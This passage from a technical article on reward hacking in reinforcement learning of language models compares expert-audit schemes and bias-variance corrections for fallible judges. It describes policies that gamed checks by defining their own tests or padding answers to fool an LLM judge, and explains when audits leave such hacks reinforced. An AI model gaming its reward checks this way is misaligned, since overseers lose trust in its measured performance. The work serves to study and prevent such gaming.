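| Full audit, fixed penalty | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.0% |

The unweighted random audits failed because a hack still earned more on average than an honest failure. With a 33 percent audit rate, a hack gets an average of 0.67 × 3.5 + 0.33 × (-2.5) = 1.52, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. This is the substitution problem again, and even a harsh penalty doesn't fix it at this audit rate. The corrected advantages also used random audits, but their weighting makes up for the groups that no expert checked.

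The fewest-passes rule removed hacking within about ten steps. It used about half as many expert checks as the unweighted random audits, because it sets the number of checks as a share of the accepted outputs, and fewer outputs were accepted as hacks disappeared. On new problems, the policies trained with random whole-group audits hacked in 49 to 62 percent of their outputs, compared with at most 0.3 percent for those trained with the fewest-passes rule.

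Counting only hacks understates the difference, because an output can define its own test function and still solve the problem. The expert check passes such outputs, so training reinforces the behaviour that leads to hacks. With random whole-group audits, 84 to 95 percent of outputs late in training defined their own tests. These turned into hacks mostly on problems that the policy couldn't solve. In a set of new problems, 32 percent of outputs were hacks on the hardest third, compared with 2 percent on the easiest third.

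The target reward for hacks also made a large difference. In LeetCode with full audits, late hacking was 21.1, 1.4 and 8.4 percent across three seeds when hacks received the same reward as failures, and the penalty eliminated it in all three. In Countdown-Code with the corrected reward, late hacking was 14.7 percent when the target for hacks was the failure reward and 0.8 percent when it was the penalty (one seed each). Giving hacks the same average reward as failures was therefore not enough to remove established hacks within 40 steps.

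The effect of dividing by the standard deviation also appeared in training. In Countdown-Code, training with the corrected reward and centred advantages ended with 0.8 percent late hacking. With the division, which was tested in only one run, the figure was 19.1 percent.

The projected audit correction from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* did badly here. It leaves the judge's reward in place, so each step keeps reinforcing hacks, and the added correction must be strong enough to outweigh that. Li and colleagues had to adapt it because the original version destroyed the policy within one step when they trained all the weights. Late hacking rose to 64.8 percent with the adapted version, compared with 15.2 percent without the projection.

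### Why unbiased corrections lost accuracy

Both unbiased corrections also suppressed hacking in Countdown-Code, but the resulting policies solved fewer new problems. The table shows their accuracy relative to the fewest-passes rule, in percentage points, on 1,000 test problems with eight answers per problem.

| Method in Countdown-Code | Late hacking, seed 1 | Accuracy difference by seed | Expert checks, seed 1 |
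|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups at random, fixed penalty (one seed) | 50.1% | -5.3 | 2,368 |
| Corrected reward, centred advantages | 0.8% | -6.1, -11.8, -7.3 | 1,341 |
| Corrected advantages, equal audit probabilities | 2.2% | -8.0, -11.5, -10.0 | 1,429 |
| Corrected advantages, more audits where few pass (one seed) | 0.3% | -1.2 | 1,498 |
| Fewest passes first, fixed penalty | 0.1% | 0 | 1,403 |
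| Full audit, fixed penalty | 0.1% | +2.1, 0.0, -2.2 | 5,089 |

In the first seed, the unbiased corrections reduced accuracy at least as much as a method whose outputs were still half hacks. So a low hacking rate is a poor sign of how well the policy has learned the task.

Some of the lost accuracy came with longer answers. The corrected reward left 3.3 to 13.9 percent of answers unfinished at the length limit, compared with 0.2 to 1.6 percent for the fewest-passes rule. But when Li and colleagues let the unfinished answers continue to twice the limit, only 9 of 1,779 were correct, and the accuracy gap stayed almost the same. With corrected advantages, answers were much longer in one seed, but the other two seeds lost even more accuracy even though few of their answers were unfinished.

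The target of the correction was not the problem. For any given batch, the corrected advantages equal the full audit's advantages on average. If training on those advantages harmed the policy, the full-audit runs would have lost accuracy too, but they stayed within about two points of the fewest-passes rule in every seed.

The run with unequal audit probabilities suggests that the noise caused the loss. It still used unbiased corrected advantages, but it audited groups with few passes more often, with a minimum audit probability of 0.1. It recovered 6.8 of the 8 points that the equal-probability run had lost with the same seed.

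The variance formula suggests why this allocation helps. In a group whose passes are all hacks, a full audit with the penalty reverses the sign of every normalized advantage. The squared changes add up to 4(K - 1), or 28 for a group of eight, whether one output passed or seven did. But checking the group takes only one label if one output passed, compared with seven if seven did. If such groups were equally common at every number of passes k and their gradients were equally long, the audit probabilities that minimize the variance would be proportional to 1/√k.

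Real groups mix hacks and correct outputs, so Li and colleagues chose the probabilities from data. They had experts check all 5,250 accepted outputs in 1,000 sampled groups, and did not count these labels in the run's total of 1,498. Li and colleagues report that Sakib and colleagues, using records of coding agents, favoured groups with *more* passes to reduce variance. The best allocation probably depends on where the hacks are.

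The evidence for the corrected reward is less direct. Its runs used centred advantages, while the full audit and the main runs of the fewest-passes rule divided theirs by the standard deviation. The division doesn't explain the gap, because the fewest-passes rule did slightly better without it, beating the corrected reward by 14.0 and 9.4 points in the two seeds where Li and colleagues tested that version on new problems. The published comparisons do not include a full audit with centred advantages, which would be the exact control.

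Li and colleagues have not identified which part of the randomness harmed training. Both corrections add noise only in groups that contain hacks, so most of the noise probably came in the early steps, before hacking became rare. A few large updates in the wrong direction could have made the policy worse in ways that later steps did not repair. Gradient clipping and the adaptive optimizer could also have contributed, since neither responds linearly to a rare, large correction.

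On LeetCode, the corrected advantages matched the fewest-passes rule to within one point on new problems. This is weak evidence of how much harm noise does, because accuracy barely changed even when half of the outputs were hacks.

The loss in Countdown-Code is consistent across seeds, but there are only three. A test on the three differences between the fewest-passes rule and the corrected reward gives p = 0.040 for accuracy on new problems and p = 0.055 for accuracy in training.

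### Smaller audit budgets

The fewest-passes rule needs more audits than the unbiased corrections do. In LeetCode, it still removed hacking in both seeds with an audit budget of 20 percent of accepted outputs. With a 10 percent budget, late hacking remained at 40.2 and 45.0 percent, because the unchecked hacks outweighed the few that experts caught. The corrected advantages ended at 0.8 percent hacking with the same 10 percent budget, because the weight on each audited correction grows as audits become rarer.

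Weighting can also help the fewest-passes rule. When Li and colleagues multiplied the rule's changes to the audited groups' advantages by 3.1, it ended at 0.04 percent with the 10 percent budget. They chose the factor by comparing its effect with that of a full audit on a saved checkpoint. Using a harsher penalty of -11.5 instead suppressed hacking for about 15 steps before the hacking returned. Each of these three results comes from a single run.

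The push on hacks at the starting checkpoint predicted such outcomes fairly well. Li and colleagues computed it for each method on about 1,000 prompts and predicted that hacking would disappear if the push was negative and persist if it was positive. They were right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded the prediction in advance.

The size of the push is much less informative. A method that adjusted its audits during training to make the push more negative ended with 47.8 percent late hacking, while the fewest-passes rule ended with 31.3 percent from the same starting point. The push includes only the advantages, but the policy's next outputs also depend on the gradients those advantages multiply.

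The smallest of these budgets is twice the running example's audit rate, so the largest weight in any unbiased run was 10, not 20. The models had 3 and 4 billion parameters, and training ran for 40 steps, too few to show whether hacking would return later. The expert checks were also exact and cheap enough to run on everything. Li and colleagues have not tested either correction with an expensive expert or with a fallible one, whose mistakes the weights would multiply.

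## Trading some bias for less variance

The unbiased corrections stopped the hacking in Countdown-Code but cost accuracy, probably because of their noise. A reward that is slightly wrong on average but much less noisy might train a better policy. The usual yardstick for this trade is the mean squared error, an estimate's average squared distance from the true value:

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

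In the running example, the mean squared error of a step's mean reward is 0.0102 with the judge alone, nearly all of it from bias, and 0.0022 with the corrected reward, all of it from variance. A reward between the two can have a lower error than either.

### Clipping and shrinking the correction

The simplest change is to set a minimum reward. With a minimum of -5, a wrongly accepted output gets -5 instead of -19 when an expert audits it. Its average reward is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (-5) = 0.70 instead of 0.

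Another option is to multiply every correction by a factor a between 0 and 1:

J + a(M/p)(R - J).

The expected reward becomes R + (1 - a)(J - R), so a share (1 - a) of the judge's error remains. The variance from the audits falls to a² times its original value.

In the running example, all judge errors are the same size and all audits have the same weight, so each floor corresponds to one value of a. The table shows what happens to a wrongly accepted output.

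| Reward when caught | Factor a | Average reward | Audit noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| -19 (corrected reward) | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| -9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 4.75 |
| -5 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 1.71 |
| 0 (substitution) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Substitution is therefore a heavily shrunken correction, with a = p.

With a floor of -5, training still favours a wrongly accepted output wherever the other outputs for its prompt average less than 0.70. If they average 0.5, discouraging the error requires a > 0.5. If every other output fails, the wrongly accepted output scores highest in its group for any value of a below 1.

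For the mean reward of one step, the mean squared error is lowest at a = 0.84. The typical error falls from 0.046 to 0.043, but the best judge weight λ gives the same reduction without any bias. Averaging over steps also does not remove the bias from shrinking. If the policy stayed the same for 25 steps, their average would have a typical error of 0.018 with a = 0.84, compared with 0.009 for the corrected reward.

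Clipping and shrinking differ when audit probabilities vary, because clipping affects only the largest corrections. In the earlier example of a confidently wrong predictor, some accepted outputs had an audit probability of 0.0038, so an error caught among them got a reward of about -260. With a floor of -19, such errors would get an average reward of 0.92. Clipping therefore removes most of the correction for outputs that the predictor wrongly rated as safe.

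*Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) shrinks the weights to minimize a bound on the mean squared error, instead of using hand-picked limits. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* limits its correction by rescaling it to a length based on the optimizer's step. This cancels the factor 1/p, but a batch with one caught hack can then get as large a correction as a batch with ten.

### Using the judge alone where weights are extreme

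A trainer could also drop the correction only where its weight would be very large. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Wang, Agarwal and Dudík, 2016) proposes this method, called SWITCH, for off-policy evaluation. For actions with a weight up to a threshold τ, the estimate uses the logged rewards, weighted as usual. For actions with a larger weight, it uses only the reward model's predictions. The sports story in the earlier news example had a weight of 10, so the estimate would use visitors' clicks on that story if τ were 20 and the reward model's predictions if τ were 5.

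A threshold of 0 gives the direct method, and a very high one gives inverse-probability weighting throughout. In the simpler case of bandits without contexts, *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that SWITCH with the right threshold is optimal in the worst case, up to a constant factor. With enough data, that optimal version is inverse-probability weighting, because the variance is then too small to justify accepting bias.

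According to *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), the results depend heavily on the threshold τ. Wang and colleagues choose the value that minimizes the estimated variance plus an upper bound on the squared bias. The bound assumes that the reward model is as wrong as possible on every action above the threshold. They tested the method on ten classification data sets converted into bandit problems, with 500 repetitions at each sample size. The version that also uses the doubly robust estimator below the threshold beat the standard estimators, sometimes by orders of magnitude. MAGIC, a rival method, estimated the bias more optimistically and tended to rely on the reward model alone.

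With uniform audits, every weight is 20, so a threshold would keep all the corrections or none. When the audit probabilities vary, it can keep some and drop others. Using the judge alone for the 400 outputs that the confidently wrong predictor rated as safe would cut the audit noise from 5.45 to 0.25 and add a bias of 0.02 to the step's mean reward. The mean squared error from audit noise and this bias would fall to about an eighth, but all 20 wrong outputs in this group would always get a reward of 1.

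The cautious rule for choosing τ would prevent this. It would keep the correction because the judge could be wrong about all 400 outputs, which would create a bias of 0.4.

### The two weights in ABC-Align

*ABC-Align* uses the expert labels themselves to decide how much bias to accept. The method extends PP-SSL and starts from the same three average gradients: g and g_T, from n examples with expert labels and with the judge's labels, and h_T, from N other examples with the judge's labels only. The update uses

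g_T + a(g - g_T) + b(h_T - g_T).

Setting a = 1 gives PP-SSL, with b as its weight λ. In the running example, a = 1 and b = 0.95 give the corrected reward with a fixed number of audits. With a = 0 and b = 1, training uses only the judge's labels.

The two weights do different jobs. The difference h_T - g_T averages zero, so b changes only the variance. The difference g - g_T corrects the judge's bias, and a share (1 - a) of that bias remains. Let B now stand for the size of the judge's gradient bias, meaning the length of the difference between the average gradients under judge and expert labels. (Earlier, B was the audit budget.) The mean squared error of the update is

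(1 - a)²B² + [(1 - a - b)²σ_T² + a²σ² + 2a(1 - a - b)C]/n + b²σ_T²/N.

Here σ² is the variance of one example's gradient with its expert label, σ_T² is the variance with the judge's label, and C is the covariance between the two gradients. The first term is the squared bias, and the rest is variance.

If N is very large, the last term disappears, and the best b for a given a is (1 - a) + aC/σ_T². Substituting this leaves

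(1 - a)²B² + a²S/n, where S = σ² - C²/σ_T².

S is the variance that the judge cannot explain, and it equals σ² times the factor 1 - ρ² from the earlier limit on savings. The error is lowest when (1 - a)B² = aS/n, which gives

a* = B²/(B² + S/n).

The minimum error is a*S/n. Every unbiased method in this family has a = 1, so its error can't fall below S/n, however many judge labels it uses. A biased method can get below S/n because it can put less weight on the few expert labels.

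The running example shows how much this could help when estimating the mean score. S is 0.083, so with n = 50 and unlimited judge scores, the best unbiased estimate has a typical error of √(0.083/50) = 0.041. The judge's bias is 0.1. Subtracting 0.09 from all its scores would reduce the bias to 0.01, and adding 0.2 would raise it to 0.3. Neither shift would change S.

| Judge's bias B | Best a | Best b | Typical error | Best unbiased error |
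|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.041 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.040 | 0.041 |

Accepting some bias helps a lot when the judge's bias is much smaller than the noise in the expert labels, but in the running example it reduces the error by only about 7 percent.

### Choosing a during training

B and S aren't known in advance, so the method has to estimate a during training. Minimizing the squared length of the update, as PP-SSL does, works for b because b doesn't change the average update. Changing a does shift the average, so a shorter update isn't necessarily more accurate. If the judge's bias points against the true gradient, for example, relying more on the judge makes the update shorter but less accurate.

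The squared length contains an extra term, 2(1 - a)H, where H is the inner product of the true gradient and the judge's bias. *ABC-Align* estimates H and subtracts this term. To estimate H, it splits the expert-labelled examples in half and takes the inner product of the gradient from one half and the judge's error in the other. The sampling errors in the two halves are independent, so they don't bias the estimate. AdaGrad then adjusts the weights a and b for the next step. Over a long run, this does nearly as well as the best fixed pair of weights.

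That guarantee is less useful for GRPO, because the policy trains on its own outputs and the best weights change as the policy does. The GRPO version therefore re-estimates B², σ², σ_T² and C at each step to compute a*. It estimates B² by multiplying the judge's average errors in the two halves, and sets negative results to zero.

The GRPO version also normalizes expert and judge rewards separately. For a labelled prompt, the expert and the judge score the same eight outputs. The code computes separate advantages from each set of scores, then mixes the resulting gradients. Mixing the rewards first and normalizing once would make the standard deviation depend on the mixture, which would invalidate the bias formula. Correcting the rewards goes wrong in GRPO for the same reason.

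### Results on reward models, DPO and GRPO

The researchers first trained a linear reward model on synthetic preferences, with 50 expert labels and 5,000 judge labels, and averaged the results over 25 trials. With an accurate judge, ABC-Align nearly matched training on the judge's labels alone and did better than PP-SSL. As they made the judge more biased, ABC-Align increased a, and its accuracy fell gradually.

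They then trained reward models on real preference data, freezing Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and training only a final scoring layer. Each step used 16 expert labels and 128 judge labels. In the main runs, the judge's labels were the human labels with a random share flipped. With 20 percent flipped and only 1 percent of the data labelled by people, accuracy on new pairs was 0.77 for ABC-Align, 0.70 for PP-SSL and 0.64 for expert labels alone.

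Another test used actual models as judges, and people labelled 5 percent of the data. The "pooled" column shows the results of treating expert and judge labels alike.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Expert labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2-large | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
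| Untrained scoring layer | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

In the last row, ABC-Align gained five points over expert labels alone, even though its untrained judge agreed with people only half the time and so provided no information about their preferences. Shrinking a noisy gradient can reduce its error almost regardless of the target, so some of the gain may come from steadier updates rather than from the judge. ABC-Align also did better with the second-best judge than with the best one.

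Tuning seems to explain part of the advantage over PP-SSL. In another comparison, with 5 percent of the data labelled and 10 percent of judge labels flipped, the best fixed weights reached about 0.69 with bias allowed and 0.67 without. With weights tuned during training, the scores were 0.68 and 0.64. So allowing bias added about two points at the best settings, and the rest of the four-point gap came from PP-SSL's poorer tuning.

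For DPO, the researchers trained all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B on about 60,000 preference pairs, again with 10 percent of the judge's labels flipped. The table shows how often the policy favoured the preferred response in new pairs. The middle figure for ABC-Align is calculated from its reported lead of two to three points over PP-SSL.

| Method | 5% labelled | 10% labelled | 30% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
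| Expert labels only | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Pooled | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| PP-SSL | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| ABC-Align | 0.72 | 0.73 to 0.74 | 0.75 |

ABC-Align performed better with 5 percent of the labels than training on expert labels alone did with 30 percent. However, ABC-Align tuned its weights with AdaGrad, while PP-SSL tuned its weight with plain gradient descent.

The GRPO experiment trained the same model on school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K, with eight outputs per prompt. An exact answer check served as the expert and a reward model as the judge. The model trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1 percent of new problems when 5 percent of prompts were labelled and 75.2 percent when 30 percent were. PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower at all three label shares, and the other two methods scored lower still.

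*ABC-Align* averages its GRPO results over an unstated number of seeds and gives no seed counts for its reward-model and DPO results. A lead of 1.5 to 2 points is hard to interpret without knowing how much the runs varied.

The experiments also provide little evidence about exploited judges. In the reward-model and DPO runs, the data were fixed, so no policy could learn to produce outputs that fool the judge. The GRPO policies could have done so, but the paper reports only their accuracy. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy trained on such problems, from GSM8K, did learn to fool a small language-model judge by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags, even though the judge had the true answers. The judge's score rose sharply, while accuracy on the test problems peaked early.

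### A bias estimate from few labels

The formula for a* assumes that B is known, but B has to be estimated from the same few expert labels whose noise the method is meant to reduce. Suppose a trainer in the running example knows S and estimates B² by splitting 50 audits into halves of 25 and multiplying the estimates of B from each half. Each half has a 7 percent chance of containing no judge error. If either half has none, the product is zero, so a is zero and any errors in the other half have no effect on the step. This happens in 14 percent of steps, although the best a is 0.86. The DPO runs had only eight expert labels per step, but they smoothed the estimate of H over many steps.

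The GRPO version calculates *a* from the same batch it then weights, so *a* also depends on which errors the batch happens to contain. *ABC-Align* acknowledges that its error formula doesn't exactly describe the resulting update. Using the previous batch to set *a* would fix this, but *a* would then lag one step behind.

Statisticians face a similar problem when combining a small randomized trial with a large but biased observational study. *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2020) describes a penalty for using the same data both to choose the shrinkage and to estimate the effect, and offers an optional adjustment for it. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) reviews a method based on a hypothesis test. The method's developers suggest setting the test's threshold from the estimated bias,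 but their theory covers only a threshold fixed in advance.

### Rare flaws and small values of a

Even a perfect estimate of B would not solve the problem of rare flaws. If the judge's only error is the earlier flaw that appears in two of 1,000 outputs, it adds 0.002 to the judge's mean score, so B² is 0.000004, while S/50 is about 0.00004. The best a is therefore 0.09, which gives the flawed outputs an average reward of 0.91. If the other outputs for the prompt average 0.5, training reinforces the flaw on average, whereas the full correction would discourage it.

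For a rare flaw like this, a* is approximately k/(1 + k), where k is the average number of flawed outputs among a step's expert labels. With 50 labels, a reaches 0.5 only when the flaw appears in 2 percent of outputs. On prompts where the other outputs average 0.5, training would favour the flaw when it appears in less than 2 percent of outputs and discourage it when it appears in more, so its frequency would tend to settle near 2 percent instead of falling to zero.

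Estimating B² makes this worse. The estimate would be above zero only if both halves of the labels contained a flawed output, which would happen about once in 420 steps. In nearly every step where an audit caught the flaw, the GRPO version would therefore set *a* to zero and ignore the flaw.

Other judge errors can limit the reward for a new flaw. In the running example, the 100 common errors keep the best a at 0.86, so a new flaw would get an average reward of only 0.14. A new flaw is most dangerous when the judge is otherwise accurate, because the method then relies on the judge most.

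Which outputs keep the bias also matters. The fewest-passes rule of Li and colleagues is biased too, but it first audits the outputs where catching a hack would change the update most, and it preserved accuracy better than the unbiased corrections. A single value of a shrinks every correction equally, whether the judge's error is harmless or the policy is learning to exploit it.

### Bias over a whole run

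The mean squared error of a single step also gives too little weight to bias that lasts. In the convergence analysis of *ABC-Align*, the average squared gradient over T steps is at most

2Δ/(ηT) + average of (1 - a)²B² + ηβ × average variance,

where η is the learning rate, Δ is how far the starting loss is above its lowest possible value, and β measures how quickly the gradient can change. A lower learning rate reduces the effect of the variance but not of the bias. The two count equally only at η = 1/β, the highest rate that the analysis allows. At a tenth of that rate, the best a by this bound would be 0.98 for the running example instead of 0.86, and 0.50 for the rare flaw instead of 0.09.

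An appendix describes a way to remove the remaining bias. The code keeps a running average of the judge's gradient errors from earlier steps and subtracts (1 - a) times that average from each update. Storing the average takes as much memory as one more gradient. The bias shrinks towards zero if the policy changes slowly enough for the average to stay close to the judge's current errors. The paper's experiments do not include this version.

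The average could lag behind a flaw that spreads quickly. If each new step has a weight of 1 percent, the average reflects only 39 percent of a constant new bias after 50 steps. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the judge that accepted approximate answers was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about that point.
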